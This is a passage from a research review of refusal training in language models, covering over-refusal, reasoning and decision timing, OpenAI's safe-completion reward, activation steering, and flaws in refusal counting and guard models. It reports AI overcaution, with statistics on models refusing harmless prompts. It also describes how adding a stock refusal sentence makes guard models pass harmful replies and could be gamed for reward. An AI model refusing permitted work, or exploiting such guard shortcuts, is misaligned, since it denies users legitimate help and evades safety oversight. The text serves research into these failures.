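Both methods passed the ordinary test perfectly. But they also made the model refuse more than a third of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, and 18% and 45% of its replies to prompts whose harm must be inferred were still unsafe. Both mistakes are what we would expect from a shortcut on the input side. SafePath greatly improved the replies to inferred harm, but a model that was more reluctant in general would improve there too. Testing it on the harmless tasks with the same structure would show whether it was recognising harm or just refusing more.

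### The decision and the assessment before it

If written reasons matter, removing them should make a model much less safe. *ShallowDefend*, whose model writes an assessment and a one-word decision before its reply, allows a fairly direct test. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a harmful aim emerges over several turns, and on an equal number of harmless conversations of similar form and length. In one version, the reward depended only on whether the decision matched the conversation's known label, harmful or harmless. In the other, a separate model judged the reply.

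The researchers removed one part at a time, using Llama-3.1-8B and the second reward. Removing the decision made the model less safe on every test, and it did worse than the original Llama against attacks written by people. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less. The researchers conclude that the defence comes from committing to a decision rather than from the deliberation before it. Another group's experiment, described in the 2025 survey, supports this conclusion. It found that simple reasoning in the training data made models about as safe as more elaborate reasoning did.

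A model that writes only a decision still computes it from the whole conversation, and the previous section's evidence suggests that its activations contain information about harm, so the result does not show that the model decided without judgment. The experiment tests whether the judgment has to be written down. The researchers report that false refusals rose without the written assessment, which suggests that it helps the model avoid mistakes. But they also write that both reduced versions refused less overall, which is hard to reconcile with a rise in false refusals.

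In a further experiment, the researchers supplied the decision themselves and let the model write only the reply. When they supplied a refusal, even the untrained model, which had only been told to use the three-part format, was safe every time. A stock opening had a very similar effect on Qi and colleagues' base models. When the researchers supplied a decision to comply, the untrained model's safety collapsed, but the trained models remained far safer. If training had taught the models only which decision to choose, their safety should have collapsed too, so training must also have changed how they write a reply after the wrong decision.

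The safety gains were large, but so was the rise in false refusals:

| Model | Version | Safe replies, average of five tests | XSTest harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 59.9% | 10.0% |
| | Format only, no training | 66.3% | 8.0% |
| | Trained on the decision | 90.4% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 46.1% | 7.2% |
| | Format only, no training | 71.8% | 14.8% |
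| | Trained on the decision | 93.4% | 26.4% |

Writing an assessment first didn't prevent this, even though half of the training conversations were harmless. The harmless ones came from an ordinary chat dataset and matched the harmful ones in form but not in topic or vocabulary, so the model could still have learned to treat sensitive subjects as a reason to refuse.

### Where does the decision form?

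A model could settle on refusing or complying before it writes out its reasoning, in which case the reasoning would not affect the decision. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested this in four open reasoning models with 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. Each model wrote five chains of thought per prompt and five replies from each chain. The researchers scored every reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance), then compared the standard deviation across all replies to a prompt with the standard deviation across replies that shared a chain.

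If one chain of reasoning always leads to a refusal and another always leads to compliance, the standard deviation is 0.5 across all the replies but zero within each chain. The chain then accounts for all the variation. In all four models, holding the chain fixed reduced the variation for many prompts. In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, so whether the model would refuse was almost certain once it had finished reasoning.

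But a chain of thought often ends by stating the decision. In one chain, gpt-oss-20b identifies the request, calls it disallowed, cites a policy category, and writes that it must refuse. The reply would follow from that last statement even if the earlier sentences had no effect. To find where the outcome became fixed, Yamaguchi and colleagues took prompts on which different chains had led to opposite outcomes, cut the chains off after each sentence, and had the model write the rest ten times from each cut.

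In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first few sentences of reasoning usually determined whether the model complied, and often the first sentence alone did. The researchers took five first sentences from its reasoning about one request concerning identity theft, all of which restated the request in similar terms. Average compliance scores were 0.98 and 0.87 after two of them, but 0.00, 0.07 and 0.18 after the other three. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher. The outcome here depends on the opening of the chain of thought rather than the opening of the reply. The model goes on to write what looks like deliberation, but its first sentence has already made one outcome much more likely.

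In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome became fixed more gradually, as one would expect if the model were considering the request. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the distilled models, which were trained to imitate another model's text, learned the form of deliberation but not its full function. They acknowledge that gpt-oss-20b and the distilled models also differ in size, so the training method may not be the cause. They also chose prompts for which the reasoning chain affected the outcome, so their results can't be used to estimate how often it does.

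*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) places the decision even earlier. It reports that activations at the first token of the chain of thought closely predict whether the model will refuse, and that passages that look deliberative have little influence on the outcome. It also finds that many existing defences mainly push models towards refusing, often with more false refusals. The study covers only open models of moderate size.

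Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar when models decide whether to use a software tool. A simple classifier could often predict the decision from the model's activations before the model had written any reasoning. Shifting the activations reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the model's reasoning then often justified the new decision. The result shows that a model can write plausible reasons for a choice that researchers imposed on it, though the study tested tool use rather than refusals.

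A decision that is readable early may still change later. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) inserted a flawed step into a model's reasoning. In hard cases, this had a lasting effect on an internal safety signal and on the decision. In easy cases, the model briefly adopted the flawed step and then returned to its original course. This could reconcile much of the evidence, because if most test prompts are easy, the first token will predict most outcomes even if the reasoning decides the outcome in many hard cases.

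*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in reasoning models with poor safety scores, a signal of refusal stayed high during the reasoning and then dropped sharply just before the reply. Safer models showed little or no drop. The researchers trained the detector for this signal on refusals of harmful prompts and ordinary replies to harmless ones, so it may partly detect harm. If so, the less safe models might have recognised the harm all along without acting on it, much like the chat models that Zhao and colleagues studied.

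When a model's reasoning contains a decision to refuse, the final answer usually follows it. In tests of two open reasoning models on prompts meant to elicit toxic text, *BEAVER* (2025) found a risky answer after only 5.8% and 3.0% of the chains that contained a decision to refuse. When the same models drafted secure code in their reasoning, the final answer was risky 22% and 49% of the time. To refuse, a model only has to carry over a one-word verdict from its reasoning, which it can do whether or not it used the reasons written before that verdict.

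## Can a model be trained to decline for reasons that fit the request?

Written reasoning lets a model assess a request, but most of the training described so far still rewards one of two verdicts, answering or refusing. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI began to reward the most helpful reply that its safety policy allows, an approach it calls safe completion. A bare stock refusal no longer earns the full reward, even when declining is right.

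### One question, two wordings

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) begin *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* with a failure of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that had learned to refuse through deliberative alignment. They asked it two versions of a technical question about setting off fireworks. Both requested the same dual-use information, meaning information with legitimate and harmful uses. o3 answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise. When they asked more bluntly how to do it, o3 replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

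This is a shortcut in the sense used earlier, because the response changed with the wording although the information, and so most of the possible harm, stayed the same. Reasoning didn't prevent the shortcut. In the published excerpts, o3 treats the first version as a design calculation and considers the weapons policy only in the second. The researchers blame training that focuses on the user's apparent intent and gives too little weight to what the answer contains.

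The paper labels the second wording malicious, although that wording states no harmful aim. GPT-5's reply to the neutral wording is better than o3's because it withholds the specifics, explains why, and points to safety standards and licensed professionals. But the paper doesn't print GPT-5's reply to the second wording, so the example doesn't show that GPT-5 treats the two alike.

### Scoring the answer

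The training has the same two stages as deliberative alignment, imitation and then rewards. OpenAI changed the choice that the examples for imitation teach. Instead of deciding whether to comply or refuse, the model picks one of three responses:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless;
- a safe completion, which stays general and leaves out operational detail, if the policy restricts the content but doesn't ban it;
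- a refusal with redirection, which gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives, if the model can't safely help even in part.

In the second stage, the model writes its own replies and two graders score each one from 0 to 1. The safety score s is 1 for a reply that follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for a borderline one. The helpfulness score h can come from doing what the user asked or from serving the user's wider interests, for instance with a clear explanation or a safer option. The reward is the product:

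r = h × s

The scores below are invented.

| Reply | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Refusal with a reason and a good alternative | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Full answer, borderline violation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Full answer, clear violation | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying h by s gives the clear violation no reward. If the reward were h + s, the violation would earn 0.9 and the curt refusal 1.2, so dangerous help would still earn three quarters as much as the refusal. If the reward depended only on whether the model correctly refused, the curt version would already score 1, and training would not push the model to improve on it.

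The graders see the request and the final reply but not the chain of thought, so they can reward a reason that suits the request without knowing whether that reason led the model to decline.

OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour so that the test is whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to doing harm. A model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example. The user's intent still counts in one case, when the user states a harmful aim outright. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should politely decline to give them even general information that it would give to anyone else.

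### What OpenAI measured

The researchers made two comparisons. The cleaner one used two experimental models designed to differ only in their safety training. The other compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, which differs from o3 in many ways besides safety training. All four models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times each. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by apparent intent, judged whether each reply broke the policy, and rated the safe replies for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

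In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than o3 on all three kinds of prompt. Its safety lead was 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

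The one loss in the controlled pair was that the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests for illicit help, the category where one would most want a model to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues think the extra failures were probably mild. Their severity grades fit that explanation, since the unsafe replies from both safe-completion models were less harmful overall than those from the models trained to refuse.

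The helpfulness gains are harder to interpret. On this scale, a bare refusal scores 1 by definition and a reply with only general safety advice scores 2, so a model could gain a point on malicious prompts by adding a paragraph of advice to every refusal, even if the advice was useless. The average also leaves out unsafe replies. Suppose one model answers half of a set of dual-use prompts fully and unsafely, and refuses the rest. It scores 1, because only its refusals count. A second model that gives a cautious partial answer to every prompt might score 3, even though the first model's users got more of what they asked for. Leaving out unsafe replies is a sensible way to score helpfulness within safety limits, but it means that the two models' averages cover different prompts.

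These objections apply less to human ratings. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They did not know which model wrote each reply and did not see OpenAI's policy.

| Pair | Model | Replies rated safe | Rated more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| Production | o3 | 85% | 32% |
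| | GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The rest were ties. In the controlled pair, the share of replies that reviewers gave the lowest of four grades, "clearly unsafe", fell by a third. The reviewers judged harm by their own standards, so the result can't come from grading one model by rules that only the other had learned.

The controlled experiment supports the modest claim that a model can learn to help more with sensitive requests while losing little or no overall safety. The improvement on dual-use prompts is the result relevant to shortcuts, because the wording of these prompts reveals the least about the user's intent.

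### Pulling look-alikes apart before teaching refusal

Safe completion changes what a model says when it holds back. It doesn't directly address the tendency of refusals to spread from harmful prompts to look-alikes. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a March 2026 paper from Huawei, works on that part of the problem, and starts from a formula for how training on one prompt affects another. After a training step on prompt x with reply y, the log-probability of the same reply to a different prompt x′ changes by about

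−η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

Here η is the size of the training step, G is the push from the training example, and A converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability. The important term is K, which measures how much the two prompts depend on the same adjustable numbers in the model. If K is large, teaching the model to refuse x also teaches it to refuse x′. The researchers applied the formula to the first token of the reply and found that K between harmful prompts and look-alikes was high at the start of safety training and stayed high throughout, so ordinary training on refusals did not separate the two groups.

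Their remedy, called DCR, adds a stage before safety training. This stage uses 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones, and 500 harmful prompts from another dataset. It trains the model to push the activations of the two groups apart at a middle layer and draw those within each group together, with the most weight on the pairs that are hardest to separate. Ordinary safety training follows, with 1,000 harmful prompts and 20,000 everyday instructions. The researchers prove, under several simplifying assumptions, that separating the activations lowers an upper limit on K. Lowering that limit doesn't guarantee a lower K, but K did fall substantially when they measured it on 25 prompts of each kind.

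The table compares DCR with the same safety training alone and with a version that simply added the look-alikes to the safety training data. PHTest is a set of 3,269 machine-written look-alike prompts. XSTest is missing because its harmless prompts were in the training data.

| Model | Training | OR-Bench answered | OKTest answered | PHTest answered | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
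| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Standard | 72% | 75% | 75% | 72% |
| | Look-alikes added | 69% | 76% | 75% | 77% |
| | DCR | 83% | 86% | 86% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 34% | 87% | 80% | 95% |
| | Look-alikes added | 53% | 85% | 83% | 95% |
| | DCR | 71% | 94% | 91% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | Standard | 59% | 89% | 85% | 93% |
| | Look-alikes added | 59% | 87% | 85% | 91% |
| | DCR | 85% | 92% | 90% | 91% |

DCR reduced false refusals in every model and lowered safety by at most two points. Adding the look-alikes to the ordinary data helped much less, which seems to conflict with Xue and colleagues' success with 248 harmless examples. But their examples matched the harmful prompts by topic and replaced the everyday instructions, whereas here 250 unmatched examples were added to 20,000 ordinary ones.

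Models trained with DCR probably don't rely on style alone to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, although the two kinds came from different datasets and could be separated that way. During safety training, the researchers tracked the smallest model's probability of refusing prompts from XSTest, whose harmful prompts are close copies of its harmless ones. With DCR, the probability rose only for the harmful prompts, whereas without DCR it rose for both kinds and for everyday instructions too.

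The method lowered Llama's score on one test of science knowledge from 45% to 39%, and a judge preferred the standard model's answers slightly more often. On Qwen2.5-7B, an older method that edits refusal directions reduced false refusals about as much as DCR but lowered answer quality more. The researchers counted refusals with a word filter, which misses refusals with unusual wording.

DCR did not teach the models how to explain a refusal, and the replies in the safety data were the same with and without it. Evidently, a model can get better at choosing which requests to decline without learning to give different reasons.

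### Steering a refusal toward an alternative

*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) changes how a model declines, with almost no effect on when it declines. The method needs no further training and adds two directions to the model's activations while the model writes.

The first is a refusal direction, the difference between harmful prompts that the model refused and harmful prompts that it answered. To find the second, the alternative direction, the researchers asked the model to decline the same harmful requests in two styles, once in a single sentence and once with an explanation of the danger and one safe alternative. The alternative direction is the average difference between the two styles, minus any part that lies along the refusal direction.

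The method steers only when the model's activations already lean toward refusing. At token i of a reply, the strengths of the two directions are

refusal: a × (1 − √(i/T))  alternative: b × (1 + √(i/T))

where T is 512, the maximum length. For Llama-3.1-8B, a was 1.5 and b was 1. The refusal direction therefore starts as the stronger of the two, at 1.5 to 1. By token 128 it has fallen to 0.75 while the alternative direction has risen to 1.5, and by the end of a full-length reply the values are 0 and 2.

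The table gives averages for Llama over four sets of harmful prompts. A reply counts as leaking if GPT-4o found anything in it that could help with the harmful aim. The last column can be calculated from the first two.

| Steering | Offers an alternative | Leaks, of those replies | Safe alternative, of all replies | Leaking alternative, of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 2.1% |
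| Refusal direction only | 24.4% | 5.5% | 23.0% | 1.3% |
| Alternative direction only | 66.6% | 24.9% | 50.0% | 16.6% |
| Both | 74.6% | 18.0% | 61.1% | 13.4% |

Kwon, Lim and colleagues stress the rise in safe alternatives, from 22% to 61% of replies. But the leaks matter more than they appear to from the 18% rate, because that rate applies to three times as many replies. For every 100 harmful requests, steering in both directions produced about 39 more safe alternatives and 11 more replies that leaked something. The leaks are probably real, since three human annotators agreed with the judge on 98% of a sample of 200 replies, but often small, since the judge was strict.

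Steering barely changed whether the models refused. Llama's refusal rates on the four sets changed by at most about one percentage point, and it answered 93.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts with or without steering. Steering didn't improve Qwen2.5-7B's replies, 90% of which already offered alternatives, and the share of safe alternatives fell from 84% to 83%.

In a variant of the experiment, the researchers applied only the refusal direction until the end of the first sentence and only the alternative direction after that. Llama then offered an alternative to just 11% of the prompts in one set and 12% in another, compared with 96% and 83% when the two directions overlapped from the start. It usually ended its reply after the stock refusal, so the alternative direction was applied too late to have much effect.

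### What developers ask for in writing

In October 2026, OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The Model Spec now combines firm boundaries with judgment, as the safe-completion policy does.

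Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the absolute prohibitions unchanged from the previous version. He welcomed a longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, which includes asking for clarification or offering a safer alternative where needed. His main complaint was that in many of the new examples several principles lead to the same answer, so the examples "fail to teach the model" what to do in hard cases. The safety data discussed earlier have the same weakness.

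Anthropic's constitution for Claude doesn't require Claude to give reasons for declining, so a short refusal with no explanation can be what Anthropic wants, though the same refusal would get the lowest mark on OpenAI's helpfulness scale. Mowshowitz sees a broader contrast between OpenAI's document, which he thinks is built on rules of action, and Anthropic's, which he thinks is built on character. He also thinks the gap has widened.

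Both documents describe how models should behave, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic uses its constitution in training and says it directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but warns that Claude might not always live up to it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI has said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is looking for training methods to help them absorb the Spec's principles.

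A reason that fits the request can also concern the developer's interests rather than danger. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its aims, and in March 2026 *Our approach to the Model Spec* still listed keeping the company's "license to operate" as a goal. If a model declines for such a reason and cites safety instead, its explanation fits the request but isn't the true one.

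### Do reasons carry over better than refusals?

Developers who want models to use judgment are betting that a model that learns why some help is harmful will handle new cases better than one that learns only when to refuse. Some evidence supports this, but it is narrow. In experiments by Kim and Kim and by Nguyen and colleagues, including reasons in the training replies made refusal less likely to spread to harmless prompts.

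It is less clear whether training a model on reasons for refusing helps it refuse new kinds of harmful requests. Even after training on policy-based reasoning, the model that Fu and colleagues tested still gave many unsafe replies when it had to infer the harm. OpenAI's experiments don't answer the question either, because o3 and GPT-5 both learned to reason over a written policy and differed in the content of that policy and in which responses were rewarded. A direct test would train two models on the same harmful prompts, one with reasons for refusing and one with bare refusals, and then compare them on kinds of harm that neither had seen.

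### When a firm refusal is the better answer

Partial help gives a model more chances to say too much. In the steering experiment, replies leaked least when the researchers strengthened only the refusal direction. The slight loss of safety in OpenAI's controlled pair also suggests this, since it occurred on malicious requests for illicit help. The OpenAI researchers also acknowledge that people hide harmful aims by giving plausible purposes, then nudge a model from general discussion toward specifics. If the model declines the whole subject, they have no general discussion to start from.

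A related weakness of the reward formula is that a definite violation scores zero, the minimum, whether it would help a shoplifter or someone making a biological weapon. If a detailed answer has probability p of being a clear violation, then under the invented scores it averages 0.9 × (1 − p), while the safe partial answer scores 0.7. The detailed answer therefore scores higher on average whenever p is below about 22%. That may be a reasonable risk for most subjects, but for a few it is much too high, and a developer would need either a harsher penalty or a fixed rule.

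Fixed rules are also easier to check. If a model should never give a certain kind of help, a tester can look for a single exception, and a user who tries to bargain soon learns that it doesn't work. When the right amount of help depends on context, two testers may disagree about whether a reply went too far. Explaining exactly where the limit lies can also show a user with bad intentions what to leave out of the next request. Fixed rules also require less capability from the model. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues think outright refusal was the right policy for early models that didn't reason, and many small open models in use today are closer to those models than to GPT-5.

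Biology is the hardest case for this argument. Refusing everything that sounds related to dangerous pathogens would block much ordinary teaching and research. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the safe-completion model in OpenAI's controlled pair was as safe as the refusing one and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Graders rated the harm moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Partial help evidently doesn't have to be less safe on average, but an average over 620 prompts is little reassurance to a developer worried about one catastrophic answer in a million.

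A firm boundary settles what the model does once it has recognised a dangerous request, and the recognition can still be careful. That is a good reason to keep the reply fixed in a few areas of extreme harm, and where a user has announced a harmful purpose, but it doesn't support the shortcut of assigning a request to one of those areas just because it contains the word "virus".

### A longer template?

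Several of the results above suggest that a model that has learned to decline, explain and suggest an alternative may just have learned a longer stock reply. In Kwon, Lim and colleagues' experiments, a single direction, averaged over many unrelated requests, was enough to produce the whole pattern. Llama's steered replies typically opened with "I can't provide" and continued, a sentence or so later, with "However, I can provide information on". The direction pushed the model toward an alternative in the same way whatever the user had asked, and only the details came from the model's own knowledge of the subject.

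In a similar training example from OpenAI, a user asks about walking out of a shop with unpaid earbuds. The chain of thought classifies the request as help with theft, then plans the reply in shorthand: "stealing is wrong, consequences etc. Maybe suggest abiding by the law." The final answer fits the request and recommends saving up for the earbuds, but the plan would suit almost any petty crime.

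A new formula could also recreate the problem, as "Thank you for asking!" did in Kim and Kim's experiments. If "However, I can" appears in training only after sensitive requests, the model could learn to associate it with sensitive words.

The best evidence against the objection is the improvement on dual-use prompts. A model like o3 fails on these by answering in full, so a more elaborate refusal would help only if the model also used it in more of the right places. In OpenAI's controlled pair, safety on dual-use prompts rose while helpfulness on harmless ones didn't fall, so the model hadn't just become more reluctant overall. The fall in severity is also harder to explain by a template, because it is a change in the content of unsafe replies.

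A fixed form isn't necessarily a fault in a refusal, as long as the reason and the alternative change with the request. Doctors and librarians also turn people down in familiar phrases. The greater risk is a new kind of false refusal. Under the old training, a model that mistook a harmless question for a dangerous one said that it couldn't help, so the user knew they had been refused. With three responses to choose from, a model can give a vague, general answer to someone who deserved a precise one. The user may not realise that the model is withholding anything, and anyone counting refusals will record the reply as help.

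## Can the tests tell judgment from a well-worded template?

Whether a vague reply counts as help or as a refusal depends on how researchers identify refusals, as do most of the refusal rates given so far. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing applications built on language models, lists three automatic methods: searching the reply for phrases such as "I cannot", running a classifier trained to detect refusals, and asking a general language model to judge. People can also read the replies, but this is slow, so researchers mostly use it to check an automatic method.

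### How phrase matching fails

Suppose a user asks why a loaf didn't rise, and the model replies, "I'm sorry your bread came out flat. The yeast was probably old." The model has answered the question, but a test that checks replies against a list of refusal phrases will count this as a refusal if the list includes "I'm sorry." Another user asks for the answers to a homework sheet, and the model replies, "Your teacher set those problems for practice. Try the first one tonight." The model has declined, but the test counts the reply as an answer because it contains no phrase on the list.

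The second mistake can be very common. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biological risks, compared several methods with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. Of the replies that phrase matching flagged, 93% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly those worded indirectly. A judge model trained for the task found 93% of the refusals, and 87% of the replies it flagged were refusals.

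The position of the phrase matters too. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) checked 67 flagged replies by hand and found that 63 were real refusals. The other four were full answers with the phrase in the middle. All 54 replies that began with a listed phrase were refusals. A stock opening is therefore good evidence of a refusal, but its absence is much weaker evidence of an answer.

On other material, matching overstates the refusal rate. It did so in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), which concerns requests from people defending computer systems, where it agreed with human readers on 80% of replies. In *CompOrca*, Glass and Miron (2026) applied a widely used list of refusal phrases to 4.2 million training examples. According to labels from a large judge model, only 12.6% of the replies the list flagged were refusals, and it found just 6.3% of all refusals. Much of this failure comes from different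 definitions of refusal. Glass and Miron counted every reply that didn't deliver what the user asked for, including replies to unanswerable questions, whereas the list was built to score short, formulaic refusals of harmful prompts.

### Judges disagree about what a refusal is

Judge models usually do better, but they also make mistakes. Glass and Miron ran their judge over the data five times, and more than half of the replies it flagged in any one pass were not flagged in at least one of the others. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), human readers found a substantive answer in 136 of 500 replies that a small judge model had labelled as refusals.

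Researchers often measure agreement between a judge and people with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the share of replies on which they agree and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 90% and chance would give 50%, κ is 0.8.

Joad and colleagues found that human labels agreed with WildGuard, a classifier that detects refusals and harmful content, with a kappa of 0.93. Kim and Kim found only 0.60 for the same classifier. Both groups used replies to XSTest, and Kim and Kim also used replies to OKTest. The gap is probably due mainly to Kim and Kim's stricter definition of a refusal. Joad and colleagues also left out replies on which their three annotators disagreed, which removed the hardest cases.

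Kim and Kim's own judge, which followed that definition, reached 0.81. Five graduate students supplied the human labels, but no two rated the same reply, so the study can't show how well people agree.

### How much the counting affects earlier results

Phrase matching distorts a comparison least when the models were all trained on the same refusals, as Xue and colleagues' models were. The drop in refused school maths problems is too large for differences in wording to explain, but they might explain the much smaller rise in answered harmful requests.

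Arditi and colleagues also counted refusal phrases, but acknowledged that this detects memorised refusals without showing whether a reply is coherent or harmful. They therefore added Llama Guard 2, which checks replies for harmful content. When they removed the refusal direction, stock phrases became rarer and harmful content more common, so this result doesn't depend on wording alone. In the opposite experiment, they added the direction and models refused harmless requests. Llama Guard 2 can't help there, because a list of yoga's benefits and a refusal to give one are both safe. A phrase count also can't show whether the direction makes a model decline or only write the words of a refusal.

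Nguyen and colleagues defend phrase matching by citing earlier research that found it close to human judgment on XSTest and OKTest. They also found that Llama Guard 3 usually detected fewer false refusals than matching did in their trained Gemma models. In the untrained Gemma model, however, matching gave a false refusal rate of 0.4% and Llama Guard 3 gave 3.2%, probably because a base model doesn't use the standard phrases. Matching may likewise undercount false refusals in the models trained with reasoning.

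Matching responses against a list of refusal phrases would have been useless for Kim and Kim's main comparison, because rationale-only training removes those phrases. A judge checked against human judgments was the better choice, even though it was strict. Joad and colleagues' refusal rates also come from a classifier checked against human judgments.

### When a guard model relies on the stock sentence

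A guard model is a separate model that checks prompts and replies for harm. Developers use guards to filter a chatbot's output, and researchers use them to score safety. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that guards can take refusal wording as a sign that a reply is safe, even when the rest of the reply is harmful.

They traced the problem to the training data. Developers of guards often get safe replies from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful replies from models without safety training. In one dataset, WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". In another, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A guard can therefore do well in training by looking for a refusal, without checking what else the reply contains.

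To test this, the researchers added a sentence of refusal to replies that people had labeled harmful, leaving the rest unchanged. As a control, they added sentences that didn't refuse anything. The table gives the share of 282 harmful replies for which at least one of three added sentences changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. The last column gives the results of repeating the refusal test after a correction described below.

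| Guard model | Refusal added | Control added | Refusal added, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

WildGuard originally caught 67% of the harmful replies, so the added refusals made it miss more than half of those it had caught. For the larger Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard models, refusals changed the verdict only about two percentage points more often than the controls did. The shortcut is weak in those two models on this test, though Llama Guard 3 8B changed its verdict more often on a second dataset.

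Some guards also label whether a reply is a refusal. When an added sentence changed the harm verdict, the refusal label often stayed the same. These guards could therefore correctly label a reply as complying with a harmful request and still rate it safe because of the refusal wording.

Two guards trained on Aegis2 data were hardly affected by the refusal wording. Aegis2's developers had added 5,200 safe replies that explain a danger, offer an alternative or change the subject. These additions make refusal wording less useful for recognising safe replies, though they don't teach a guard that a refusal can accompany harmful content. The comparison isn't controlled, since the guards differ in other ways too.

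Feng and colleagues corrected the other seven guards by switching off a small part of each. Their method learns a mask M that divides a guard's attention heads and neurons into a part to keep and a part to remove. It minimises

λ₁ × L_correct(M) + λ₂ × L_shortcut(1 − M) + γ × (size of the removed part)

The first term requires the kept part to reproduce the guard's normal verdicts, and the second requires the removed part to reproduce the guard's shortcut mistakes. The third keeps the removed part small, and that part ended up with between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components.

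The average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while general accuracy and the recognition of real refusals hardly changed. Some of the improvement may come from guards labeling more replies of every kind as harmful. For instance, Llama Guard 3 1B flagged more harmful replies after the correction, but its overall score fell slightly, so it must also have flagged more safe ones.

### If the guard supplies the reward

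Feng and colleagues tested guards as filters and didn't train a chatbot on their verdicts. But suppose a guard like the uncorrected WildGuard supplied the safety score s in the reward formula for safe completion, r = h × s, with s set to 1 for "unharmful" and 0 for "harmful". Take a harmful answer with an invented helpfulness score of 0.9. WildGuard misses about 33% of harmful replies, so the answer's average reward is 0.9 × 0.33, or about 0.3. Adding a refusal raises the share missed to about 70% and the average reward to about 0.63. That is higher than the 0.5, also invented, that a refusal with a good reason and an alternative received in the earlier example. Training would then favour replies that apologise and then help with the harmful request anyway.

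A milder effect is probably more common. In WildGuardMix, 78% of the non-refusals to harmful prompts are labeled "harmful". A guard trained on this data might therefore tend to label a safe reply harmful if the reply explains the danger without a stock refusal. If the guard's verdict set the reward, the chatbot would learn to put the stock refusal back.

General language models used as judges can have a similar weakness. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) showed 11 older models, including GPT-4o, two copies of the same reply, one with an apology added, and asked which was safer. The right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the copy with the apology, while Command R tended to choose the one without it and Command R Plus was hardly affected. The effect was smaller when the judges compared replies from two different models. Adding apologies to one model's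 replies then changed its win rate by at most 15 points.

Judges that agreed more with people weren't necessarily less sensitive to apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if most of the safe replies in a validation set contain an apology, a judge can agree with people just by detecting apologies. Like an ordinary safety test, a comparison with human labels therefore can't distinguish judgment from reliance on stock wording unless the sample includes harmful replies that apologise and safe ones that don't.

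This bias is unlikely to explain the better results for NEST, which trains on natural responses instead of fixed refusals. A bias toward refusal wording should have favoured the fixed refusals, but when Zhang and colleagues rescored their Llama models with Llama Guard 3, it found 35.6% of replies unsafe after training with NEST and 44.6% after training with fixed refusals. NEST's advantage was smaller when measured by the share of replies with usable harmful detail, which was 20.8% with NEST and 23.5% with fixed refusals.

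### "Cannot" and "should not"

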